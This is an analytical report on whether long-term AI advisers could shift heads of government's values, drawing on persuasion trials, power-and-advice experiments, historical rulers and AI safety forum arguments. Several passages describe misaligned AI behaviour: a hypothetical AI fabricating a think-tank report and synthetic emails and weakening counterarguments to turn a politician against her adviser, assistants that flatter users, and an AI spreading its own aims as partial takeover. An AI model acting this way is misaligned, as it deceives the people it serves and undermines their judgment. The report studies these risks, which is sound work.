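We have figures to put into the formula for opinions, but the result is impossible. Conversations with AI moved agreement with a policy by 12.9 points out of 100, and in the 2025 study of 19 models about 39 per cent of the effect remained after a month. If the effect faded at a steady rate, about 97 per cent would remain from one day to the next. Daily conversations would then eventually raise a person's agreement by more than 400 points on a 100-point scale.

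So at least one assumption is badly wrong, possibly that effects fade at a steady rate. If 97 per cent of an effect remained from one day to the next, less than 1 per cent would be left after five months, but Hackenburg and colleagues found 14 per cent left after five to ten months. Over ten years, the small part of the effect that hardly fades would matter most.

The formula also assumes that the thousandth conversation has the same effect as the first. If there is a limit to how far anyone can move, each conversation will move her less as she nears it. She may also grow resistant to an argument she has heard many times, and other people may push her the other way. The table shows how far she would move if each of these were true on its own, again with e at 0.1.

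| Change to the assumptions | 50% survives | 95% survives |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| She can move at most 1 standard deviation, and each push shrinks with the room left | 0.18 | 0.69 |
| Each push is 5% weaker than the last | peaks at 0.17, then fades | peaks at 0.75, then fades |
| Other people push back by 0.08 per conversation | 0.04 | 0.4 |

Persistence still matters a great deal in every row, but the largest shifts no longer appear. Growing resistance makes the most difference in the long run. With 95 per cent surviving, the shift peaks after about 20 conversations and has fallen to 0.06 by the hundredth.

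The three-week trial gives a little evidence about which row is realistic. The flattered group's extra preference for AI appeared early and then stayed about the same. The formula predicts roughly this pattern if people have four conversations a week and only half of each shift survives, because the shift would then reach 90 per cent of its limit within the first week. Saturation could produce the same pattern. The trial measured a preference about advisers, though, and a value might behave differently.

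Three things could make the shifts larger than the formula predicts. If people follow advice more readily as they feel closer to the adviser, e would grow with time, although in the moral advice experiments people's opinion of the AI made little difference. Other people would also push back less if the head of government stopped confiding in them. Finally, Sharma and colleagues add that people who act on distorted judgments end up in situations that reflect those judgments. If she dismisses a loyal minister because loyalty has come to seem less important, he is no longer there to remind her why it mattered. Her circumstances would then help keep the shift in place, which would raise r.

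### A trial that would settle it

A trial would have to estimate r for values over months. Participants could use the AI adviser daily for two years, then switch to a neutral assistant or use none for six months, to see whether any change outlasts the conversations.

The researchers would randomly assign each person an assistant that leans one of two ways, for example towards openness to change or towards conservation on Schwartz's circle of values, so that the news and ageing would affect both groups alike. A third group would use an ordinary assistant, and a fourth would try to go without, though some of its members would surely use one anyway.

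Participants would fill in the 57-portrait questionnaire twice before the study began, to show how much scores vary by chance, and then every three months. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest value scales like Schwartz's for tracking long-term users. The researchers would also ask a spouse or colleague to describe each participant, and have participants make choices on subjects the assistant never raised. Ideally the participants would be people in their fifties with real responsibilities, such as mayors and company directors, whereas half of those in the DeepMind trial were 32 or younger.

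The two leaning groups would need about 1,570 people each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations. If scores before and after correlate at 0.7, adjusting for the first scores cuts that to about 800. But if the same share of people dropped out or failed the checks as in the month-long trial, the researchers would have to enrol about 2,100 per group, and losses would probably be higher over two years. If they found no difference, ten years of the same gentle leaning would look much less dangerous, at least for people like the participants.

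The main obstacle to a trial of whether an AI adviser can shift people's values is ethical. The adviser might change those values permanently, and an ethics committee would be unlikely to let researchers attempt that in secret. If the researchers told participants which way the assistant leaned, the participants would watch for it, and the trial would no longer test influence that people don't notice. As a compromise, researchers could let participants rule out in advance any direction they would hate to move in, tell them that the assistant will lean in one of the others, and reveal which at the end. An independent monitor could stop the trial if anyone changed a lot. People who agreed to this would probably be unusually open to change, so the results might overstate the effect on a wary politician.

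A trial with no deliberate steering would be much easier to approve. Researchers could compare styles that chatbots already have, such as flattering and neutral, and measure participants' values before the trial, just after it and a year later. This could detect unintended drift, but not the effects of an AI that manipulates people patiently. Akbulut and colleagues could start by asking their 992 participants Schwartz's ten questions again, since they already have the first answers.

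## The historical record of rulers and their advisers

The chatbot trials used paid volunteers, few of whom probably held much power. A head of government's values might be harder to change, because power tends to make people sure of themselves, or easier, because the people around her have reasons to agree with her and may not tell her when she starts to sound different. Psychologists have tested how power affects people's use of advice, political scientists have tracked leaders' beliefs over their careers, and historians have studied rulers whose advisers were famous for their influence.

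### Power and advice in the laboratory

In a typical experiment on advice, someone estimates a quantity, sees another person's estimate and then gives a final answer. Researchers measure how far she moved:

weight on advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

The weight of advice is how far people move from their own estimate towards an adviser's, as a fraction of the gap between the two. If someone guesses that a jar holds 20 dollars in coins, the adviser says 30 and the person settles on 24, the weight is 0.4. Most people move less than halfway, although averaging two equally good guesses would usually be more accurate. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 people. On average, they moved 32 per cent of the way towards advisers who sounded poor, 37 per cent towards advisers they knew nothing about, and 48 per cent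 towards advisers who sounded good.

*The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy* (See, Morrison and colleagues, 2011) tested whether power lowers the weight people give to advice. The researchers asked 208 people about to start a business degree how much power they had at work, and asked their colleagues how open these people were to advice. Colleagues rated those with more power as slightly less open to advice, but the link was statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for other factors, such as whether colleagues thought the person a good leader. In a second study, 63 students guessed the tuition fees of seven American universities. Those who felt more powerful in their relationships moved their guesses less towards another student's answers.

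Neither study shows that power was the cause, so See and colleagues ran two experiments in which people wrote for a few minutes about a time when they had power over others or a time when they lacked it. In one experiment, a control group wrote about their recent meals. *Power, Competitiveness, and Advice Taking* (Tost, Gino and Larrick, 2012) reports four experiments that used a similar exercise, and the table includes the second.

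| Experiment | People | Weight on advice after recalling a lack of power | After a neutral memory | After recalling power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| See and colleagues, coins in jars | 254 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| See and colleagues, tuition fees | 126 | 0.25 | not tested | 0.19 |
| Tost and colleagues, coins in jars | 132 | 0.63 | not tested | 0.14 |

See and colleagues found that recalling power also made people more confident in their first answers, which seems to partly explain why they revised those answers less. In the fees experiment, the powerful group's final answers were off by an average of $10,015 and the other group's by $8,748. That gap could be due to chance (p = 0.086), so the evidence that power makes people less accurate is weaker than the evidence that it makes them less receptive.

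Tost and colleagues also varied how good the adviser was. In their third experiment, people who had recalled lacking power completely ignored advice from a top performer in 6.7 per cent of their judgments. People who had recalled having power ignored it in 56 per cent, about as often as they ignored advice from an average performer. Tost and colleagues think that powerful people see an expert as a rival. In their last experiment, everyone recalled having power. Those who expected to cooperate with the expert on a later task ignored the advice in 15.1 per cent of their judgments, while those who expected to compete ignored it in 38.7 per cent.

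There are reasons to be cautious about these results. GBH News' *In extremely rare move, Harvard revokes tenure and cuts ties* (2025) reports that Harvard dismissed Francesca Gino, one of the paper's three authors, after an investigation concluded that she had manipulated data in at least four studies. She denies any misconduct, and GBH News does not name this paper among the four. But her collaborators report on Many Co-Authors, a website recording who handled the data in their joint papers, that she was involved in collecting the data for all four of this paper's experiments. The difference in the table also corresponds to a Cohen's d of about 1.4, which is very large for a few minutes of writing.

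A related claim, that power makes people worse at seeing other points of view, has not held up either. FORRT's *Power and Perspectives Not Taken* lists one attempt to replicate it, which failed. The safest reading is that feeling powerful makes people somewhat less receptive to advice, by about the amount that See and colleagues found.

### How far the results reach a head of state

In *Power, Confidence, and Decision-Making*, a summary for their university, See and Morrison apply the finding to chief executives and presidents of countries, but the studies tested neither group. The most senior participants were incoming business students, who were 28 years old on average and managed seven people. The others felt powerful for a few minutes after recalling a memory.

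The tasks also had correct answers, and See and colleagues distinguish factual judgments from attitudes, on which people often go along with others to avoid disapproval. They cite an earlier experiment in which people who had recalled having power were more likely to say what they really thought of a dull task instead of echoing other people's enthusiasm. If that result is sound, leaders would be harder to change than most people through social pressure, which is one way groups like those at Bennington College changed their members.

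But every participant committed to an answer before seeing the advice. See and colleagues suggest that if the advice came first, powerful people's answers might end up as close to it as everyone else's, because they would not yet have formed a judgment to feel confident about. On most subjects a head of government reads her briefing before she has a view. And if powerful people mainly resist advisers who threaten their standing, she will be more open to one who seems to be on her side and wants nothing from her.

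### What leaders believe before and during office

Political scientists have studied real leaders, though mostly their beliefs about how the world works. Saunders, in *Transformative Choices*, divides leaders by whether they think threats ultimately come from how other countries are run internally. She argues that this belief shapes how they weigh the costs and benefits of an intervention and whether they try to remake the other country's institutions. She mainly compares John F. Kennedy, who held this belief, with Lyndon Johnson, who cared more about how other countries behaved abroad.

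Johnson kept Kennedy's secretary of state, secretary of defence and national security adviser, yet the two presidents approached Vietnam differently. This suggests that what a president already believes can matter more than who advises him. But the war had also got worse by the time Johnson was making the decisions.

In her later book *Leaders at War*, Saunders traced presidents' views back to the years before they took office. Two reviewers for ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, praised this approach, but one of them, Reiter, doubted how much the earlier views explain. Another reviewer thought she underplayed how many overlapping beliefs shape a leader's response.

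"Operational code" studies measure a leader's beliefs over time. Alexander George, a political scientist, set out the idea in 1969 as ten questions about a leader's outlook, such as whether politics is basically harmonious or hostile and how much control a leader has over events. Researchers now usually answer them by counting verbs in speeches. To score how hostile a leader thinks the world is, they take the verbs she uses for what others do and calculate

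score = (cooperative verbs − hostile verbs) ÷ all such verbs

A speech with 60 cooperative verbs ("support", "promise") and 40 hostile ones ("threaten", "attack") scores 0.2 on a scale from −1 to 1.

These studies mostly find that a leader's broad outlook is stable, and that when it shifts, the cause is usually a shock. Stephen Walker, Mark Schafer and Michael Young (1998) found a shift in Jimmy Carter's speeches after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. Carter said within days that the invasion had changed his opinion of the Soviet leaders more than anything else in his time in office. Jonathan Renshon (2008) found that George W. Bush came to see the political world as more hostile after the attacks of 11 September 2001. But Akan and Johnna Malici (2005) found little change in Fidel Castro or Kim Il Sung after the end of the Cold War, even though both lost their main backer.

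Nobody has a reliable figure for how often leaders' beliefs change, because researchers tend to pick leaders who lived through something dramatic. Still, lasting change among these leaders tended to follow major public events, as it did in the panel surveys. Speechwriters choose many of the verbs that determine the scores, so a new speechwriter could change a leader's score even if her outlook stayed the same. The scores also measure beliefs rather than values, so they can't show whether Carter valued peace any less after he came to think the Soviet leaders were more aggressive.

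### Seneca and Nero

In AD 49 Agrippina, the wife of the Roman emperor Claudius, brought the philosopher Seneca back from exile to teach her son Nero, who was 11. Nero became emperor at 16, and Seneca stayed on as his adviser and speechwriter until AD 62, working closely with Burrus, the commander of the imperial guard. Seneca had about 13 years with Nero, starting at an age when values are still forming.

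Ancient writers thought Nero's first years went fairly well. But he probably had his stepbrother poisoned within months of taking power, and he had his mother killed in 59 and his wife in 62. In 65 he accused Seneca of joining a plot against him and ordered him to kill himself.

According to the Roman historian Tacitus, Nero's advisers Seneca and Burrus hoped to keep him to harmless pleasures if he rejected virtue. Miriam Griffin, in *Seneca: A Philosopher in Politics* (1976), is wary of crediting Seneca with particular policies and sees his influence mainly in how he handled the emperor in person. This kind of influence works only while the adviser is there. When Burrus died in 62, Seneca's position collapsed, and Nero turned to people who encouraged him. If Seneca had changed Nero's values, we would expect more of the change to have lasted.

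Seneca's essay *On Mercy*, addressed to Nero early in his reign, shows how Seneca tried to teach someone who could have him killed. He imagines the young emperor reflecting that the gods have chosen him to decide life and death for whole nations, then praises him for having shed no blood. Such praise can give a ruler a reputation to live up to, but it can also confirm his opinion that he is exceptional and needs no correction.

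Nero's case is a weaker test of moral teaching than it looks. The biographer Suetonius says that Agrippina steered Nero away from philosophy because she thought it unsuitable for a future ruler, so Seneca may have taught him mostly public speaking. The main accounts also date from decades or more after Nero's death, when Roman writers had strong reasons to portray him as a monster from the start. And we can't know how Nero would have behaved without Seneca, who may have delayed or prevented much bad behavior.

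### Rasputin and the Russian imperial couple

Grigory Rasputin, a Siberian peasant with a reputation as a holy man, met Tsar Nicholas II and his wife Alexandra in 1905. Their only son had haemophilia, and Alexandra came to believe that Rasputin's prayers kept the boy alive. She probably trusted him as much as any ruler's wife has trusted an adviser.

Rasputin's influence on appointments grew after Nicholas left the capital in 1915 to command the army. Alexandra wrote to her husband almost every day and often passed on the opinions of "our Friend" about who should be a minister. Russia had four prime ministers in the 18 months before the monarchy fell, and Rasputin had supported some of the worst choices. But in November 1916 Nicholas wrote to Alexandra that their friend's views of people were sometimes strange and that he wanted to make up his own mind about his interior minister, Alexander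 Protopopov. Alexandra went to see Nicholas, and he kept Protopopov.

There is much less evidence that Rasputin changed what Nicholas or Alexandra cared about. In January 1895, ten years before he met Rasputin, Nicholas told a delegation that hopes of giving elected representatives a share in government were "senseless dreams". The couple had also welcomed a French healer, known as Monsieur Philippe, before they met Rasputin. Nicholas made the biggest decision of his reign, going to war in 1914, even though Rasputin had begged him not to.

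Rasputin probably strengthened convictions that Nicholas and Alexandra already had. They believed in autocracy and distrusted educated critics, and they could treat a peasant's assurance that ordinary Russians loved their tsar as evidence that they were right. By December 1916 Alexandra was urging her husband to be like Ivan the Terrible and crush his opponents, although the war and the hostility of nearly everyone in politics might have led her to that position without Rasputin.

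Much of what people believed about Rasputin at the time was false. Douglas Smith's biography *Rasputin* (2016) argues that the rumours about his power did more damage to the monarchy than he did. Politicians who wanted to weaken the tsar and relatives who wanted to protect him from his own mistakes had reasons to overstate what Rasputin could do. Rasputin did too, because people who wanted favours brought him money.

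### Gorbachev and "new thinking"

Mikhail Gorbachev, who became leader of the Soviet Union in March 1985 at the age of 54, is the best candidate for a ruler whose values changed in office. His new approach to foreign policy, called "new thinking", held that nobody could win a nuclear war, that no country could be secure by making others insecure, and that interests shared by all humanity came before class struggle. In December 1988 he told the United Nations that every nation had the right to choose its own system, and announced a cut of half a million troops. The following year he let the communist governments of eastern Europe fall without sending in the army.

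The idea that humanity comes before class is close to a statement about values, and adopting it would count as a rise in universalism in Schwartz's terms. *The Gorbachev Factor* (Archie Brown, 1996) describes how Gorbachev began as a reforming communist and moved towards social democracy. The change lasted after he fell from power and his advisers dispersed. He helped found a social democratic party in Russia and defended his main decisions until he died in 2022. Nero, by contrast, showed little sign of Seneca's teaching once Seneca had gone.

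It is much harder to say what part the advisers played. Robert English's *Russia and the Idea of the West* (2000) traces the new ideas to Soviet specialists who had read Western work and met Westerners for decades. Several of them, including Alexander Yakovlev and Anatoly Chernyaev, became Gorbachev's closest aides. Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth give more weight to the Soviet economy. They argue that it could no longer support a military contest with the United States, so any sensible leader would have looked for a way out. The Chernobyl nuclear disaster in April 1986 also affected Gorbachev deeply, and he often mentioned it when discussing nuclear war.

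Comparing Gorbachev with colleagues who lived through the same events can help separate the effect of those events from the effect of advice. Yegor Ligachev, for a time the second most powerful man in the party, saw the same economic reports and sat in the same meetings about Chernobyl. He supported the early reforms but became a leading opponent of the later ones. Events alone therefore don't explain Gorbachev's change, but the two men may have diverged because of their characters rather than their advisers.

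Gorbachev also chose the people who influenced him. In 1983 he visited Canada, where Yakovlev was the Soviet ambassador, and the two talked for hours about what was wrong with their country. They found they largely agreed, and Gorbachev helped bring Yakovlev back to Moscow. Stalin's police had arrested both of Gorbachev's grandfathers, so he may have cared about limiting state violence long before he had advisers.

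The political scientist Janice Gross Stein (1994) describes Mikhail Gorbachev as an "uncommitted thinker" on security, who came to office without firm views on it and learned by trying things. This fits the experiments on values that people have never had to defend. It also suggests that a head of government would be most open to an adviser on subjects she had hardly considered before taking office. Her staff and her AI adviser would both reach her early on those subjects.

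### Why the record misleads

Contemporaries often blamed an adviser because it was safer than blaming the ruler. English rebels who rose against Henry VIII's religious policies in 1536 professed loyalty to the king and demanded that he dismiss his minister Thomas Cromwell. Historians who rely on such complaints will overestimate how much advisers influenced unpopular policies. Advisers also exaggerate their own influence, especially in memoirs, and several of Gorbachev's aides wrote memoirs.

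Agreement between rulers and their advisers is poor evidence that the advisers influenced the rulers, because rulers choose their advisers. Advisers who disagree may also leave or lose their jobs, so those who remain will mostly be people who agreed from the start or changed their own minds. If a ruler and her adviser think alike after ten years, a historian can infer little about the adviser's influence without knowing how far apart their views were at the beginning.

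Flattery makes changes in values even harder to detect in the historical record. A courtier who wants to keep his place praises what the ruler already values, and she may come to value it more. On Schwartz's questionnaire, this would appear as a rise in a score that was already high. In a historical record, it would look as if nothing had changed, because the ruler would be acting in character. If Alexandra's belief in autocracy grew stronger because Rasputin reassured her, her priorities changed, even though she never came to value anything new.

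The record is also biased in the opposite direction. Historians write about advisers who became notorious, usually because they hid their influence badly or because it ended in disaster. An adviser who slowly changed a ruler's priorities without provoking anyone would leave few traces, and the ruler would probably describe the new priorities as her own conclusions. The lack of clear cases is therefore only moderate evidence that such influence is rare.

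### What held human advisers back

Human advisers have had rivals. Seneca competed first with Agrippina, who had given him his position, and later with courtiers who told Nero that he had outgrown his teacher. Nearly every minister and several grand dukes worked against Rasputin, and a group of aristocrats murdered him in December 1916. Yakovlev spent years arguing against Ligachev in front of Gorbachev, who tried to keep both men on his side.

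Advisers also die or fall ill, and their influence often depends on someone else who may die first, as Burrus did. They have too little time with the ruler. After 1915 Nicholas was hundreds of miles from Rasputin and heard most of his opinions through his wife's letters. Gorbachev had to spend time on the economy, the party and the army, which left less for Chernyaev.

Rulers have reason to discount what advisers tell them, because advisers have interests of their own. Seneca became one of the richest men in Rome while he advised Nero, and his enemies pointed this out to the emperor. A minister usually has a department to defend or a career to think about, and an experienced leader learns to allow for this.

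A few human advisers have escaped most of these limits for a long time. Otto von Bismarck served Wilhelm I of Prussia, later of Germany, for 26 years, defeated one rival after another and regularly got his way by threatening to resign. Wilhelm reportedly said that it was not easy to be emperor under such a chancellor. Bismarck talked him into policies he disliked, including taking the title of emperor, but Wilhelm seems to have remained the same conservative Prussian officer. He knew that Bismarck was pushing him and often resented it, so even 26 years of changing a ruler's decisions need not change his values. All of this evidence comes from people advising people, so it leaves open whether an AI adviser would escape the limits that held back most human advisers.

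## Arguments about how likely AI-reshaped rulers are

Bismarck advised Wilhelm for 26 years. No AI system has advised a ruler for that long, so people have to reason from scenarios about how likely AI is to reshape a ruler's values. Most of them write on online AI safety forums, and most have in mind AI systems far more capable than today's.

### The adviser who is usually right

*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, a LessWrong post, is about AI systems that are better than humans at every job done on a computer and have aims their developers didn't intend. Its author thinks a leader would have every reason to believe such an AI, because it has usually been right and following its advice has usually worked out well. For this reason, the author thinks people are wrong to picture persuasion as a salesman working on a reluctant customer.

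In the post's main example, the AI wants a politician to believe that her longtime adviser is undermining her. It tells her so in its usual helpful tone. Her chief of staff mentions that the man has been absent a lot. A think-tank report that the AI fabricated describes his foreign policy advice as poor, and constituents' emails, some of them synthetic, demand action on an issue he told her to ignore. When she asks for the opposing case, the AI gives her the weakest arguments for it. She also remembers that she once dismissed its warning about an infrastructure bill and that her state then spent $40 million on emergency repairs.

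The author lists influences on belief, including a source's record, colleagues' views, repetition and self-interest, and argues that a capable AI could use nearly all of them. A habit of checking claims is the hardest to exploit, but the author expects most officials not to keep it up, partly because rivals who simply trust their AI will move faster. The author doesn't claim that an AI could convince anyone that 1 + 1 = 3.

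A reader's comment gives a real case in which nobody set out to deceive. British police banned an Israeli football club's fans from a match, and their evidence included an AI system's made-up account of an earlier visit by the team to Britain.

The politician's values don't change in the example. She turns against her adviser because she still cares about loyalty and has come to believe he is disloyal. The author expects an AI to leave people's identities alone, since it can usually frame a request to fit what they already believe. So the post is a strong argument that an AI could steer rulers, but it gives little reason to expect that an AI would reshape their values.

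### Deference or persuasion?

One commenter on the post expects AI systems to play roughly the role that technical advisers play now. Those advisers are often biased, for example exaggerating threats from their own field, and politicians trust them too much or too little, but democracies have survived this. He would worry only if leaders could no longer follow the issues even with help from rival advisers, and if doing the obvious thing would be catastrophic. He also asks what disastrous belief an AI could spread that human advisers could not.

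The author replies that an AI would be adviser, assistant and filter at once. The author adds that misaligned human advisers have found it hard to influence many decision-makers, and that leaders have still done most of the thinking about whom to believe. The commenter accepts that leaders would be tempted to defer to such a capable AI on every strategic question. But he would call this deference to competence, not persuasion, and he finds it odd that the argument of a post about persuasion hardly depends on how persuasive the AI is.

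Whether the danger comes from an AI's eloquence or from a leader's deference to it affects what one would do about the problem. If it came from eloquence, developers could limit it by making systems less persuasive, and experiments with debaters would be a good way to measure it. If it comes from deference, an adviser with dull prose and an excellent record is just as dangerous as an eloquent one. Testing would then have to show whether the adviser deserves trust on questions the leader can't check, and a record of correct answers on other questions is weak evidence of that.

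The commenter's point about survival is good, but it relies on human advisers having had rivals with different biases. If every ministry used the same AI system, they might all err in the same direction.

### Decades of reflection with an honest AI

Seth Herd, who writes about AI alignment, is hopeful about rulers whose values change. In 2026 he and a pseudonymous co-author published opposing essays on what would happen if a superintelligent AI obeyed one person or a few. They had exchanged drafts about ten times, so each could answer the other.

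Herd argues that most people wish others more good than harm, and that their circumstances largely determine how they behave. Past rulers had to fear that a rival would overthrow and perhaps torture them, and their courtiers lied to them. A ruler with a loyal superintelligence and no rivals would be safe, and could get the truth by asking for it. Herd expects that over decades or centuries she would hear her critics, resolve contradictions in her beliefs and become a better person. He puts the chance of a good or very good long-term outcome at 90 to 99 per cent, though he says his uncertainty is large. The main risk he sees is that the ruler is a sadist, because safety would not make a sadist better.

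His co-author expects terrible outcomes, because rulers have usually treated people worse the more power they had over them. The same king, Leopold II of Belgium, was good to Belgians while his regime brutalised the Congolese. A ruler with powerful AI would not even need her subjects' labour. Even a well-meaning ruler could impose her religion or ideology on everyone. Herd answers that Leopold wanted rubber, whereas a ruler whose AI could supply everything would have no such motive.

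They also disagree about how an AI adviser would affect a ruler. The co-author thinks that rulers will refuse any AI that second-guesses them, and that a yes-man AI would let a ruler grow more self-important until other people seemed less real to her. Herd thinks that a superintelligence would flatter a ruler only if she asked it to, and that she would remember asking.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) offers Herd some support. In its experiment, 1,500 people faced decision problems from 30 areas, said which way they were leaning, chatted with an AI and then decided. The AI was mildly flattering and framed its advice to sympathise with their first inclination, yet on average the chats moved people away from that inclination. But the co-author is worried about an AI that a ruler has chosen for its flattery and used for years, which a single chat can't test.

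A different objection, from a reader, is that nothing guarantees an adviser would lead the ruler towards the tolerant concern for everyone's welfare that Herd expects. It could just as well tell her, perhaps truthfully, that she would be happier as a Confucian, a Christian or a Scientologist. The reader imagines an all-powerful three-year-old who gets whatever he requests and faces only the challenges he asks for. Few people would expect him to grow into the best version of himself. On this view, the ruler's conclusions depend heavily on which ideas the AI presents to her.

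Herd's hope and the fear of manipulation both assume that a powerful adult's values can change a lot over years of conversation with an AI. If core values barely move, neither honest advice nor manipulation will much change how kind or cruel a ruler is. So if the panel surveys are a reason to dismiss manipulation, they are also a reason to doubt that wise advice would improve a tyrant. The surveys cover 36 years at most, though, and Herd is thinking partly of centuries.

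He also made a fallback argument in the discussion of the essays, where he wrote that he doesn't expect anyone to change their values, because ordinary goodwill would be enough. A ruler with almost unlimited resources would only have to tell her AI to make people's lives better. This argument holds even if the sceptics are right, but the outcome then depends entirely on who gets the power.

In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Tom Davidson worries that people willing to seize power are more likely than others to be callous or self-obsessed, and that some would act from revenge or sadism. He grants that a ruler who is already secure has less reason to mistreat anyone. That security would improve her behaviour without changing her values.

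### An honest adviser that is wrong

An AI could also change a ruler's values for the worse while trying to help. Moral philosophy has no clear way to tell a correct argument from a convincing one. If developers try to make an AI good at ethics by having professional philosophers grade its arguments, the AI will learn to produce arguments that philosophers find convincing. If it is extremely persuasive and arrives at a mistaken theory, it could convince a conscientious ruler, who might be easier to persuade than a cynical one because she wants to do right.

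One proposed remedy is to penalise the AI in training whenever it convinces people of something provably wrong, in the hope that it would become worse at defending falsehoods in general, including moral ones. The person who proposed this doubts that this particular method would work, and it is unclear whether what the AI learned from questions with provable answers would carry over to ethics.

Some writers compare human values to image-recognition software, which works on ordinary pictures but fails badly on strange ones. An AI that searches for what a ruler finds most compelling may likewise find cases where her judgment fails. Others reply that people's gut reactions are a safeguard. Someone whose grand theory requires killing a whole class of people should conclude that the theory is wrong. This safeguard worked when the readers recoiled at an AI telling them that laptops have feelings.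 It probably works less well on new questions, such as whether AI systems should have rights, where people's instincts conflict or are missing.

This argument is about AIs like Herd's ideal adviser, which is honest and far more capable than any human. Its honesty would keep it from asserting what it believes to be false, but it could still be wrong about what matters.

### Shifting values in the open

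*Partial value takeover without world takeover*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that an AI with odd aims might do better by promoting them openly than by hiding them until it could seize power, as people commonly assume it would. In the post's example, an AI that likes red vertical stripes near the letter X could design a flag, spread a new emoji, or take its tastes for granted while talking to billions of people a day.

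The author argues that an AI gets no bonus for taking over everything. Controlling 1 per cent of the world might give it about 1 per cent of the future on average, which could be a better bet than a slim chance of controlling all of it. People would see this kind of influence coming more easily than a secret plot, but it could start much earlier, before any AI was capable of a takeover. It also isn't necessarily bad, since both sides gain if people enjoy the flag. A reader adds that this depends on how much the AI wants, since an AI that wanted everybody to spend all day making striped flags would be a serious problem.

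The post's examples of human change, such as whether people like little moustaches and the opera, are closer to attitudes than to values, and the author says the deeper values may have stayed the same. But politicians follow their voters, so if AI systems slowly changed what a country's public admired, its head of government might change too, even if her own adviser were perfectly neutral.

### Barnes's long-term assistant

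Beth Barnes made an early case for taking AI persuasion seriously in *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021). She accepted the evolutionary argument that people should be hard to manipulate in short interactions with someone they don't trust. Friends and partners probably influence people far more than strangers do, but their time is limited in a way that an AI's would not be.

Of the several kinds of system Barnes described, the closest to this topic is an assistant tailored to one person. It gives correct answers about daily life, where the user can check them, and generally sounds wise. Barnes asked whether it could become good enough that the user would have about a 50% chance of going to it rather than to friends with questions whose answers they can't check. Such a user would also let it filter much of what they read and would find it hard to switch to another product. Barnes counted this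 as only moderately competent persuasion.

She expected this sort of AI to arrive early, because a conversation gives developers feedback within hours or days, while training a system to carry out plans over months is much harder. In one of her scenarios, assistants learn to argue well for what users already think and to present the other side weakly, because users reward them for it. She guessed that the danger was perhaps a tenth as large as the danger from AI systems seeking power for themselves, and called her probabilities very made-up.

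Chatbots have since beaten expert human persuaders in short conversations, but nobody has tested her long-term assistant. The month-long ChatGPT trial came closest.

Her proposed defences included not building systems that are too good at persuasion, limiting the time people spend with AI, and learning to tell manipulative systems from others. A time limit is hard to apply to a head of government who uses an AI adviser for most of their work. Restricting the technology also carries a risk. Clark (2026) points out in his newsletter, *Import AI 462*, that if only governments had persuasive AI, power could become concentrated in them, and authoritarian ones could use the technology to stay in office.

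### Four conditions

None of these writers gives a probability that an AI adviser will change a ruler's values. One way to estimate it is to multiply the probabilities of four conditions, each assuming the earlier ones hold. The ruler would have to rely on an AI for years, its advice would have to lean steadily one way, her values would have to move with it, and the drift would have to go uncorrected.

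The figures below are illustrations, not estimates. The two columns differ only in how easily her values move.

| Condition | If values are hard to move | If values are easy to move |
|---|---|---|
| She relies on an AI adviser for years | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Its advice leans steadily one way | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Her values move with it | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Nothing corrects the drift | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| All four | about 0.9% | about 9% |

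In full, 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.00875, and replacing 0.05 with 0.5 gives 0.0875.

**Reliance.** Governments are adopting AI quickly. In January 2026 the American defence secretary announced that Grok would join Google's AI on the Pentagon's network. But relying on AI for years is a stronger condition than adopting it, and many heads of government leave office after four or five. People also seem warier of AI that acts than of AI that advises. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), participants compared AI advisers, and more of them opted out when then asked about using the AIs in roles with more autonomy.

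An AI adviser would probably lean towards some values. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) cites work that found systematic, reproducible political and cultural biases in widely used models, and warns that users who take the output as neutral may adopt those values without knowing it. The chatbots from three companies all shifted people towards personal success. But developers replace their models often, so ten years of advice would come from many versions. If one leaned towards order and the next towards freedom, their effects would partly cancel. The lean would be steadier if it came from something that lasts, such as a company's commercial interests or the feedback its users give.

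The low figure for movement is based on the panel surveys, in which at most about 5 per cent of people changed lastingly on any one question, and on the shift that Rahman and colleagues measured, which faded quickly. The high figure is based on the assumption that ten years with an adviser that consistently leans one way would have roughly the same effect as four years at Bennington. The two-week result from Teng and colleagues would also support a higher figure, if it holds up.

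Neither figure comes from watching a person in her fifties with such an adviser. The low one is probably too low for constant, deliberate pressure, and the high one is probably too high for a single voice. A value of 0.15 would give a total of about 2.6 per cent.

If an AI adviser were gradually changing a ruler's values, her husband or a newspaper might notice, or she might lose an election. She is less likely to notice the change herself. *Boosting metacognition in entangled human-AI interaction to navigate cognitive-behavioral drift* (2026) defines drift as a gradual and often unnoticed shift away from a baseline, towards a state the person would not typically have reached alone. A second AI checking the first would help most with false claims. It could point out that a think-tank report was fake, but it would have more trouble catching an adviser that mentions order a little more often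 than freedom, because no single sentence is wrong.

The tenfold gap between the columns comes entirely from the figure on which the evidence is most disputed. With the sceptic's figure of 0.05, the total can't exceed 5 per cent even if the other three conditions are certain. Raising the chance of reliance from 0.7 to 1 would increase the total by less than half in either column.

If twenty leaders faced these odds independently, the chance that at least one would be reshaped would be about 16 per cent in the low column and 84 per cent in the high one. But many leaders could use the same system, so their odds might not be independent. The expected number of reshaped leaders would be the same, but the system would tend to reshape several or none, and any it reshaped would lean the same way.

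### Conditions that go together

Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if each one is estimated assuming the earlier conditions are met. People tend to estimate each one as if it were independent of the others, which can make the result too low.

Suppose one leader in ten is isolated, with few people around her whom she trusts. Her values have a 32 per cent chance of moving, and if they do, there is a 95 per cent chance that nothing corrects them. For the other nine, the figures are 2 per cent and 45 per cent. The averages are the same as in the low column, 5 per cent and 50 per cent. But the chance of both happening is now

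0.1 × 0.32 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.02 × 0.45 ≈ 0.039

instead of 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025. The total rises from 0.9 to about 1.3 per cent, and nearly 80 per cent of that risk comes from the isolated leaders.

Besides being isolated, autocrats stay in office longest, which gives them the most time to come to rely on an adviser. They also have the fewest people who can safely tell them that they have changed. An adviser that changes a leader's values could also influence whom she appoints, which would remove some of the people who might have corrected her. An autocrat's overall chance of being reshaped by AI could therefore be well above the average ruler's.

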